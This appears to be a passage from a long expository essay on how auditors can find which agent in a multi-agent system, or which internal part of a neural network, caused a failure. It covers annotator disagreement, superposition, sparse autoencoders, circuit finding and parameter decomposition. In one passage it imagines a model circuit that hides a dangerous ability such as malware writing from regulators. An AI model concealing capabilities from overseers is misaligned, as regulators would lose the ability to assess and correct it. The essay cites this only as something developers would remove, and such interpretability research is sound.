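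The experts who write the benchmarks' answers are often unsure of them. Zhang and colleagues' three annotators marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain. When they voted on one another's uncertain cases, they sometimes disagreed, and they discussed those cases until everyone agreed. Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement before any discussion. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

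Some of the uncertainty comes from missing records. Who&When's logs include what the agents produced but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues, who were promoting a rival benchmark, estimate that nobody could reliably find the cause of failure in at least 21% of the logs. An auditor with incomplete logs would face the same difficulty. If experts cannot tell which step in a log was at fault, a judge's score on that log is weak evidence of the judge's ability.

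Other disagreements arise because a failure has more than one cause. If the searcher reports 5 days instead of 3 and the calculator also fails to subtract the five days in June, no single correction would fix the result, so there is no decisive error. In such cases, *DCFA* chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This works for a report with ten errors, but it is hard to apply to a leave balance that is either right or wrong. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the agents, but this does not identify a repair.

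*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats failure attribution as a question that may have several reasonable answers. Its benchmark combines the attributions of several annotators and allows more than one step to have contributed. It also scores the judge's explanation and the action the judge thinks the agent should have taken. An auditor who disagreed with the judge about the step could still use the explanation, because she could check it against the log.

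Identifying several faults at once is difficult. Jiang and colleagues tested their network on runs in which more than one agent could be at fault, using a score that combines precision and recall. The network scored 86 out of 100 for identifying the faulty agents, but only 32 for matching each agent with the right type of error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 73 and 11.

### When agents do not keep to their roles

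Roles can also leave responsibility unclear. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe a run in which the user wanted somewhere within a five-minute walk, and the web-browsing agent ignored this limit. The orchestrator may not have passed the requirement on clearly, or the browsing agent may have overlooked it. CHIEF has a rule for a related problem, in which agents get stuck in a loop. Under this rule, the orchestrator is at fault if it keeps giving the same instruction after repeated errors, but the other agent is at fault if it still fails when the orchestrator tries new approaches. The rule is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about who ought to be responsible, and another auditor could judge differently.

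A harder problem is that one agent can do another's job. The kettle's heating element cannot do the switch's job, but agents often run on the same language model and differ mainly in their prompts and tools. The searcher in the leave-balance team could easily do arithmetic, regardless of its prompt. Some methods look for differences between an agent's behaviour and its assigned role. Such a difference would be a useful clue, but it need not be a fault, since an agent may make a run succeed by acting outside its role.

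Suppose the searcher reads the records correctly but also calculates the balance, gets it wrong and sends "15 days left" to the calculator, which copies the figure. A judge who sees only the role descriptions and the final draft would probably blame the calculator, because arithmetic is its job. The calculator did fail to do its own sum, but the wrong figure came from the searcher. An auditor who can read the calculator's input will see that it already contained that figure.

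## Why a trained network does not come divided into functions

An agent has a name and a written role, even when it does another agent's work, but the parts of the network behind it have neither. Suppose an auditor traces a wrong figure to the answer writer and wants to know which part of that agent's network produced it. Much like a biologist with an organ, she has to work out the parts and their functions by studying the network, because nobody can give her a list of them.

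### How scientists divide a system that nobody designed

*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) describes how biologists usually work out a system's parts and what each part does, drawing on *Discovering Complexity* (1993), which Bechtel wrote with Robert Richardson. In their terms, decomposition means identifying only the smaller tasks, and localisation means finding the parts that perform them.

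Scientists often begin by assigning a whole activity to one part. In 1861, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area in the frontal cortex. In 1874, Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different areas. Researchers who continue in this way often discover feedback between the parts, and Bechtel and Richardson call such a system integrated. The macaque's visual system, for example, has 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of the possible number, though some regions still process colour and others shape or movement.

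Bechtel warns that a list of tasks drawn up in advance may not match a system's real parts. A programmer regulating a steam engine might write separate steps to measure its speed, compare this with the desired speed and adjust the valve. In James Watt's governor, two arms on a spinning spindle swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and a linkage closes the steam valve. Each part has a job, but none of them compares the two speeds. Trained networks can also work in unexpected ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only afterwards.

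The strategy may also fail altogether. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that some explanations in neuroscience already violate both decomposition and localisation. *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* defends localisation as a research heuristic. It seems right for an auditor to treat it the same way, starting with the assumption that a network divides into parts and dropping it if it stops helping.

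Functional decomposition is most likely to help if the system is what the economist Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts interact much more within themselves than with each other. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) gives his two conditions, which are that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Simon's example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. After a few hours, all the cubicles in a room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ. One thermometer per room is then enough, and someone trying to find out why a cubicle is cold should start with the room it is in.

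But a weak connection can have a strong effect. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that non-linearity makes it harder to disentangle the influence of connected subsystems. Suppose a neuron switches on when its total input exceeds 10. If its own group supplies 9.9, a distant neuron that adds only 0.2 switches it on. Networks contain similar non-linear steps in nearly every layer.

### Evidence from trained networks

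A network that processes an input in a single pass has no obvious short and long run, so researchers test looser versions of Simon's condition. One version is that neurons form groups with stronger connections within them than between them.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) removed the weakest connections from each trained network, then compared it with 320 copies with each layer's weights shuffled. Every network trained on pictures of clothing divided into groups more cleanly than all 320 of its copies. So did two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits, but only one of the ten trained on small colour photographs did, and five of those ten divided less cleanly than every copy. Even the successful networks remained "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that large image classifiers were reliably more divisible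 than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions.

A group of strongly connected neurons does not necessarily have its own function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) cautions that "modular" means something different in graph theory than in engineering. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested whether such groups specialise by removing them and by generating images that activate them strongly. The groups showed some specialisation compared with random groups of neurons.

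The best evidence on large language models comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave six models 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most. These neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. The researchers then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those that an altered version of the problem would produce, and tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% when the tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they were not.

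This division of labour is real, and nobody designed it. But the divisions are too broad to help much with the answer writer, which needs language for every reply and arithmetic for many. Even within a domain, most of the important neurons differed from task to task. The separation was also weaker for social reasoning, where the two figures were 7.9% and 2.0%.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for divisions that do not follow individual neurons. A network might keep one kind of information in the sum of two neurons' activations and another in the difference. Each neuron then carries both kinds, but the sum and the difference are separate directions, and a set of such directions defines a subspace. They trained networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and tried to separate the parts used for two of them, responding in the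 opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They removed each proposed part in turn and scored how far this harmed one task without harming the other.

| How the researchers divided the activations | Separation, softplus network | Separation, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Into subspaces at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Into subspaces at other angles as well | 0.70 | 0.47 |

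An auditor who examined only neurons would have concluded that the tanh network had no separate parts. However, Saha and colleagues chose the two functions in advance and trained the division to separate them. Someone who did not suspect the bear detector of relying on snow would have no reason to look for a snow subspace. For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues mainly tested whether each subspace grouped similar items, such as sentences with the same grammar, but a network may keep two kinds of information apart without using them in separate computations.

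Finding damage that harms one task but spares a second, and other damage that does the reverse, is also weaker evidence of separate parts than it seems. Bechtel cites work from 1996 in which a single connected network produced the same pattern. He replies that different regions of that network were doing different work. This is plausible, but those regions were not separate pathways.

### More features than dimensions

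A feature is a property of the input or the computation that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Researchers keep finding neurons that respond to several unrelated features rather than one each, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. Whole layers are too coarse to serve as parts, and some features may extend over several layers.

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Imagine that two neurons in the answer writer have to record three features of a passage: whether it is a table, whether it concerns pensions, and whether it uses a foreign currency. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

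v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 for features that are present and 0 for the rest, the two neurons hold

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying h by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. Any two different directions give −½ this way, so each feature reads as 1 along its own direction and −½ along the others. The later layer can remove this interference by setting negative readings to zero.

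| Features present | Readings | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Table and pensions | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone comes through perfectly. When two occur together, each comes through at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out, so the passage looks as if it had none. If each feature is present in 1% of passages, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 0.03% of passages. If each is present in half the passages, two or more occur together in half of them.

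Training might favour the shared arrangement because it gives a lower error when features are rare. Let p be the chance that a feature is present. The expected squared error of the three readings is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If the network instead gave two features a neuron each and always output p for the third, the error would be p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the shared arrangement has about one sixty-fifth of that error. The two errors are equal at p = ⅓, and above that, leaving a feature out gives the lower error.

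An auditor who switched off these neurons one at a time would not find a distinct function to write on a function sheet for either. Without the first neuron, the table feature vanishes and the other two drop to 0.75. Without the second, the table feature is unaffected, but a pension passage and a foreign-currency passage both give the readings 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so the later layer cannot distinguish the two passages.

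Looking at directions instead of neurons helps, but choosing new coordinates for the plane cannot, because three features cannot each have their own coordinate when there are only two. Superposition could also cause failures that go unnoticed in testing. If pension rules involving foreign currencies nearly always appear in tables, all three features occur together far more often than they would if they were independent, and the network loses them in the cases where they matter.

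Real networks have thousands of dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful. Some networks have features that are not directions.

A part's contribution may also depend on what the rest of the system is doing. For biological parts like this, *Getting over Atomism* proposes a contextualist decomposition, which amounts to adding conditions to the description of a part's function. An auditor could record that a neuron helps detect tables in one sort of passage and pensions in another, though the list of conditions might become too long to use.

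### Parts that cover for each other

Removing a part may not show an auditor what it does, because other parts may compensate. Suppose the answer writer gives "twenty" a lead of 4 points over "sixteen", and one attention head, A, supplies all of it. A later head, B, raises the lead to 3 whenever it is lower, so B adds nothing while A is working. If the auditor removes A, B adds 3 points and the lead falls only from 4 to 3, so A appears to contribute 1 point instead of 4.

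She can get a different answer by holding B at its original output of 0 while she removes A. The lead then falls from 4 to 0. Both measurements are correct. To explain this reply, she needs to know that A supplied 4 points. For a developer planning a repair, it matters more that deleting A would lower the lead by only 1 point.

If the two heads pushed the reply towards the wrong answer, removing A would leave the reply unchanged, and the auditor might wrongly clear A. She would have to remove both heads, just as some failures in the leave service disappear only when she corrects two components together. Testing every pair among 1,000 heads would take 499,500 trials, and a third head might also act as a backup.

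Some developers encourage this redundancy by using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Even without dropout, training does not penalise a network for using more neurons than it needs, as Han and colleagues note of the models they studied. But the large drops in accuracy in their experiment show that the rest of the network could not fully compensate for the neurons they had altered.

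### Several maps of one network

Two decompositions may fit a network equally well. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so adding the same amount to x₁, x₂ and x₃ leaves both neurons unchanged. A pension table sets the neurons to (½, √3/2). An auditor could describe this point as "table" and "pensions" together, as "foreign currency" with a value of −1, or as a fourth feature, "pension table". She cannot tell from the activations alone which description is right, so she has to add an assumption, for example that features are rare and never negative.

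Researchers who extract features from language models encounter something similar, called feature splitting. Depending on the settings they choose, they find a few broad features or many narrow ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a problem only for people who expect one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and organisms without asking which level is the real one. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose.

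Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite view, that each network has a unique underlying explanation. They require a faithful explanation to reproduce the network's activations at every layer as well as its outputs. This requirement is valuable because it rules out plausible explanations that describe a method the network does not use. For example, if a leave calculator adds 25 and 3 before subtracting anything, an explanation that starts with 25 − 10 gives the right total but the wrong intermediate value. But the requirement does not distinguish "table and pensions" from "pension table", since both descriptions give the same activations.

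Williams and colleagues' standard is more practical for an audit. An auditor can use either of two maps if they predict the same results when she changes the network, and she can run the experiment if their predictions differ. She should still say which map she used, because an auditor with another map may name and locate the same fault differently.

### What counts as a fault when nobody assigned a function

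Even a perfect map would leave the problem of what counts as a fault. The kettle's strip is faulty if it fails to cut the current, because its designer put it there to do that. A part that nobody intended for anything cannot be faulty in this sense, but it may still cause harm, even by behaving exactly as training rewarded.

The classifier that learned to tell bears from dogs by the snow in the background might have one part that detects snow. When shown a dog in the snow, the network answers "bear". Philosophers have several accounts of what gives a part its function, and whether the snow detector has failed depends on which account is used.

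| Account | What gives a part its function | Function of the snow part | When the part is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | What somebody meant it to do | None | Never |
| Selection | The effect for which a selection process kept it | Detecting snow | When it misses snow |
| Causal role | What it contributes to the system | Raising the score for "bear" when there is snow | Only by some outside standard |

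The selection account of function comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but natural selection kept hearts because they pump, so pumping is their function. Training resembles selection because it repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the loss, which tends to strengthen parts that help. The resemblance is imperfect because natural selection acts on many organisms, while training adjusts all the weights of one network together. A weight with no effect on the loss may keep its random starting value, so some parts of the network may have no selected function.

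But training leaves better evidence than evolution does. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight, activation and loss value. If the developers had saved copies of the classifier throughout training, an auditor could check when the snow part appeared and whether the loss fell at the same time.

The causal-role account is closest to the way researchers talk about networks. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) treats a part's function as the role it plays in the mechanism, and notes that designers often do not anticipate the roles that emerge in training. The account also covers the kettle's lid, because holding steam against the strip is one of the lid's roles. But it cannot distinguish good roles from bad ones, since keeping the current on counts as a causal role of a corroded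 strip.

Training can only partly stand in for the missing designer. It carries some of the developers' intentions, since they choose the examples and the loss function to express what they want. But the developers of the bear classifier wanted it to recognise bears, and training on their pictures rewarded it for recognising snow. An auditor who treated the training process as the authority on what the parts are for would have to conclude that the snow part was working correctly. The training loss also covers only the examples that the developers supplied, whereas a designer can say how a part should behave in a situation she had not considered before.

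### Whether causal roles and system requirements are enough

The auditor may not need the internal parts to have intended functions. Somebody can still state what the whole system must do, such as recognise dogs whatever the background. The auditor can then call a part faulty if its causal role makes the system break that requirement.

This works well for the snow part. The auditor suppresses its activity, checks that the dog now gets the right label, and runs other pictures through the network to see what the change has damaged. She can do this without knowing whether anyone intended the part to exist.

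The approach can also distinguish parts that do similar things but serve different purposes. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that each make a model withhold information. With the first, the model hides a dangerous ability, such as writing malware, from regulators. With the second, it withholds the home addresses of public figures. With the third, it withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. A description of causal roles might put all three under "conceals what the model knows", but a developer should remove the first and keep the others. Developers can use system requirements to make that distinction, but only if somebody has written rules about regulators, privacy and medical emergencies.

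A harder test is the circuit of multipliers and adders in which F should be 12 but is 10. Suppose M1 always outputs 2 less than the product of its inputs, and the engineer knows what F and G should be but has no specification for any component. She measures X and gets 4. With a specification for M1, that reading would prove that M1 was broken, but without one, she can't tell whether 4 is wrong. She could correct F for every input by adding 2 to the output of either M1 or A1, so she knows where a repair would work but not which component is at fault.

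This may matter less inside a single network than in a pipeline, because one developer usually answers for the whole network and nobody has to divide the blame between suppliers, as with M1 and A1. The auditor can report which part causes the system to break which requirement, and on which inputs, then list the changes that would prevent the failure and what each would damage.

The reply is weaker for an audit before release, when nothing has gone wrong yet. An engineer who knows what the metal strip in a new kettle is for can take it out, heat it, and reject it if it doesn't bend. An auditor who knows only the parts' causal roles and the system's requirements can't reject a part until she has found, or correctly predicted, an input on which it makes the system fail.

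## Recovering a decomposition from a network or training one in

An auditor needs a list of the answer writer's parts to find which one produced a wrong figure. Researchers can try to get this list by analysing the finished network, or they can train a network to divide more cleanly. Analysis works on networks that companies already use, but it may identify parts that the network doesn't have. Special training gives researchers more control over the parts, but so far the resulting networks are small or need a lot of compute for what they can do.

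### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that describes the activations of the network under study. It takes the activations a at one point and rewrites them as a weighted sum of fixed directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the two steps as

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec

The function σ usually sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts each W and b. Each dᵢ is a column of W_dec and, if the method works, the direction of one feature. The weight fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current input. The directions form a dictionary that can have many more entries than the network has dimensions, so it can in principle separate features in superposition.

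Training minimises

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The reconstruction error, ‖a − â‖², is small when the weighted sum is close to the real activations. The sparsity penalty is small when few features are active, so minimising it keeps the description short enough to read. The developer chooses λ to balance the two. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest weights.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for the two neurons that represent three features of a passage as directions 120 degrees apart. If the passage is a table, the activations are v₁, and a dictionary containing that direction has a loss of (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the strength the autoencoder assigns to the feature. The loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder assigns the feature 90% of its real strength, and it misses any feature with a strength below 0.1. A smaller λ would reduce these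 errors but let more features into each description.

Now suppose the passage is a table about pensions. The lowest possible loss is 0.36 when the directions for "table" and "pensions" are used together. If the dictionary also has a direction for "pension table", the loss falls to 0.19, because the penalty applies to one weight instead of two. Training therefore tends to add the extra direction when there is room, even if the network itself combines two features. This is one way feature splitting arises. An auditor reading the dictionary would find a "pension table" feature and might not learn that changing how the network handles tables would also change how it handles pension tables.

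Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to reduce the problem. They are trained to reconstruct the activations from the first few directions in a list alone, and also from successively longer portions of the list. This encourages them to put common, general features near the start.

### Testing a dictionary against known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others can occur only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". None of the autoencoders they tested recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Another design, which picks directions one at a time, reconstructed the activations better by exploiting interference between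 features, without learning the features themselves.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a larger gap between reconstruction and feature recovery on their own artificial data. Three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the true features.

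Korznikov and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on real language models with versions in which they fixed either the directions or the pattern of active features at random.

| Test | Trained dictionary | Partly random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| How well people or models can interpret the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Whether a few features are enough to identify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Whether changing features changes the output as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

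Given these results, an auditor can't cite an interpretability score of 0.90 as evidence that she has found the network's own features. Trained and random dictionaries may both still be of some use, since a long enough list of random directions will contain some that happen to fit almost any concept.

The tests are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited *SAEBench* (2025), the standard collection of measures. Chanin scored the same dictionary five times with different random seeds. One measure, targeted probe perturbation, averaged 0.094 in one of its settings, but two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be trustworthy. When he trained several variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

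Spurious correlation removal is the measure closest to the bear detector's problem. The tester trains a classifier on examples in which two attributes always go together, such as being a doctor and being male. She then removes the features most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. In some settings, dictionaries scored worse on this measure the longer they were trained. An auditor could not use such scores to choose a dictionary for removing the influence of snow, but she could try several and test the repaired detector on pictures of dogs in snow.

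An auditor who already suspects that a network relies on snow may not need a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods for finding where a network represents a concept chosen in advance. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, in which the researcher specifies how the network's answer should change when the concept changes, and the program searches for a part of the activations that has this effect. A dictionary is more useful when the auditor has no suspicion to start from, but she is then least likely to notice that a feature is missing.

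### Finding a circuit

A dictionary lists the features at one point in a network but doesn't show how the network uses them. Researchers therefore also look for circuits, which are small sets of parts and connections that together perform a task. To find circuits, they use ablation and activation patching. Ablation means neutralising a part, for example by fixing its activation at its average value. In activation patching, researchers copy a part's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. This applies the replacement test inside a network, using an activation from another input instead of a correct output.

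Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a circuit small enough to follow completely, with 12 nodes and nine connections. Their model, trained at OpenAI on Python code, has to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron, the detector, is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another, the classifier, is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and the classifier to copy its type to the end of the text.

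To measure the effect of a part, let m be the model's lead for the double mark over the single mark. If m_A is the lead on text that opens with a double mark, m_B the lead on text that opens with a single mark, and m_P the lead on the second text after patching, then

effect = (m_P − m_B) / (m_A − m_B)

An effect of 1 means that the part accounts for the whole difference between the two runs. The leads in this table are invented.

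| Run | Lead of the double mark | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Text opens with a double mark | 6 | |
| Text opens with a single mark | −6 | |
| Single mark, with the classifier's activation copied from the double-mark run | 5.4 | 0.95 |
| Single mark, with the detector's activation copied from the double-mark run | −6 | 0 |

Patching the detector has no effect because its activation is the same in both runs, but the circuit can't work without it. If the researcher ablated the detector, the head could no longer find the opening mark, and the lead on the first text might fall from 6 to 1. Patching finds what distinguishes two inputs, while ablation also finds what both need. An auditor comparing a right answer with a wrong one should probably begin with patching, because the parts that both answers need are less likely to explain the difference.

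Testing every part of a large network separately would take too long. One shortcut, attribution, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the parts at once. Another, mask optimisation, learns an on-off switch for every part while penalising the number left on. These two kinds of method did best in Mueller and colleagues' comparison, which scored methods on how much of the network's behaviour is preserved in circuits of different sizes, so a method does well if even its smallest circuits contain the most important parts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition using the same benchmark improved their results by combining several methods and by filtering out parts whose contribution was unstable.

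Researchers can build circuits from neurons or from dictionary features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons in the layers that process each word separately describe the computation as sparsely as dictionary features do. Neurons had seemed a poor choice because many respond to several unrelated things. An auditor who uses neurons avoids the errors that a dictionary introduces, but may find it harder to say what each part of the circuit is for.

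Other researchers use transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. The cross-layer version lets each feature contribute to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a small logical network with a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced multi-step calculations with sums of one-step shortcuts, which gave the right outputs but misrepresented the mechanism.

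A transcoder that skips an intermediate step in a network's computation could badly mislead an auditor. Suppose the answer writer works out that an employee in Glasgow is in Scotland, and then that Scottish public holidays apply, but it has learned the wrong Scottish holidays. This is the network's only fault. A transcoder might connect Glasgow, Edinburgh and Aberdeen directly to the wrong holidays, and the auditor would then report three separate faults instead of the single fault in the Scottish holidays.

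### When a small circuit is the wrong circuit

A researcher can check a proposed circuit by running it alone to see whether it reproduces the behaviour. To see whether the circuit is missing anything, she can run the network without it. If the network still does the task, other parts must be able to do it too. She can also remove the circuit's components one at a time to find any it doesn't need. Gao and colleagues confirmed that their circuits were sufficient and that removing them severely damaged performance. They also had to delete a few unnecessary nodes by hand.

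*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* shows why reproducing the behaviour is not enough. Its author trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories and repeated OpenAI's method of finding circuits by pruning. Most of the models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and the circuits looked easy to interpret. One task was to continue phrases such as "when mia was at the park" with "he" or "she". The researcher then replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that "is" had to follow a male name and "when" a female one. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, even though the original model had never learned to do this. That circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

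Another task used sentences about two people, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", in which the pronoun should match the first person. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The original model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it was not using that rule. The researcher pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the circuits did well enough on the pruning examples to keep. Many of them used the opposite-gender rule. Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned and complete models.

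Pruning can go wrong in this way because it selects removals that give the desired answer. Among thousands of parts, there can be a combination whose removal gives that answer by coincidence. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied that their team had seen similar effects, and recommended a harder test in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the supposedly irrelevant parts to remove and which to leave running.

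An auditor can also test a circuit on inputs not used to find it. Sentences about two people of the same gender immediately exposed the wrong rule, but someone first had to notice that the original examples could not distinguish the two rules.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into parts, whereas dictionaries describe its activations, which change with every input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version that divides the weights so that each input needs only a few parts, but this version was slow and sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method more practical and better at recovering the known mechanisms of toy networks.

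A later version applies the idea to a complete, though small, language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = p₁q₁ᵀ + p₂q₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part pᵢqᵢᵀ measures how far the input points in the direction qᵢ and writes a proportional amount in the direction pᵢ. The remainder Δ is what the parts leave out, and training keeps it small. Another small network estimates the importance gᵢ of each part for each word of the input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential).

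The method then multiplies each part by a number mᵢ between gᵢ and 1 and runs the model with the altered weights. An essential part (gᵢ = 1) must stay fully on, while a removable one (gᵢ = 0) can be set anywhere from off to fully on. Training lowers the importances gᵢ but requires the output to stay close to the original, both for random mᵢ and for mᵢ chosen adversarially to do as much damage as possible. A further penalty discourages parts that are important for many inputs.

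The adversary can detect parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part of the answer writer adds 3 points to the lead of "twenty" over "sixteen", and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant in a simple ablation. But if the adversary removes only the first, the lead falls by 3, so the method has to mark both as important. An auditor would want this because a small change to the input might upset the balance between them.

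Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts, with an average of 205 needed for each word. The next table shows how well the model predicted text with different parts running. The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well, as a share of the total.

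| Parts running, without the remainder | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Essential parts, with the others randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The errors look similar, but models learn the most common patterns early, and most of their training produces only small improvements. A description equivalent to 12% of the training may therefore leave out much of what the model has learned about unusual cases. This is a problem for an auditor because the failures that ordinary testing misses are often unusual ones.

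The decomposition also withstands only a weak adversary. An adversary that spent 20 steps searching for damaging combinations of supposedly removable parts changed the model's predictions moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but these results still mean that some of these combinations matter a great deal.

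Parameter decomposition has a clear advantage on feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, and the method always used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting only parts that were active at least once in a million words. Transcoders used nearly all the entries they were given, however many there were. Narrow parts are a problem in parameter decomposition because the adversary can switch on several at once, making their combined output too large.

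The method can also find parts that cross the boundaries of the network's architecture. For example, it attributed previous-word attention to an interaction between two parts of the weights, each spread over several attention heads, although a single head in the second layer had seemed responsible. Ablating one of these parts greatly reduced attention to recent words, while ablating other comparable parts had very little effect. An auditor who treated each head as a component would have attributed the behaviour to that single head.

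Some of the method's parts still seemed to do two unrelated jobs. The method needed fewer parts than transcoders to make equally good predictions, but not when the researchers trained every method towards the same objective. The computing power required is another obstacle. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by decomposing only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and putting everything else into one large component. They used this to extract the part of a small language model that handles CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. An auditor could use the same approach to explain a few bad replies without mapping the rest of the network.

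### Where a fact is and where to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, a method for locating where a network stores a fact, gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit in order to replace that fact. In causal tracing, a form of activation patching, the researcher corrupts the subject of a sentence so that the model gets the fact wrong, then restores the original activations layer by layer to see where the right answer comes back. Editing often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. Tracing did help to predict success for one variant of the task, but knowing which layer the researchers had edited was a far better predictor.

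The result is less strange if an edit can change a fact somewhere other than where the network stores it, just as a repair at either M1 or A1 would correct F in the circuit of multipliers and adders. Restoring an activation shows that information passes through a location, whereas editing weights shows that the answer can be overridden there.

Since then, researchers have moved from whole layers to smaller parts, and to tests that intervene on them. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, a method gets credit for locating a concept only if changing the proposed part changes the behaviour in the expected way. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their decomposition to rewrite, by hand, the weights involved in predicting words about emotions. They present this as a proof of concept.

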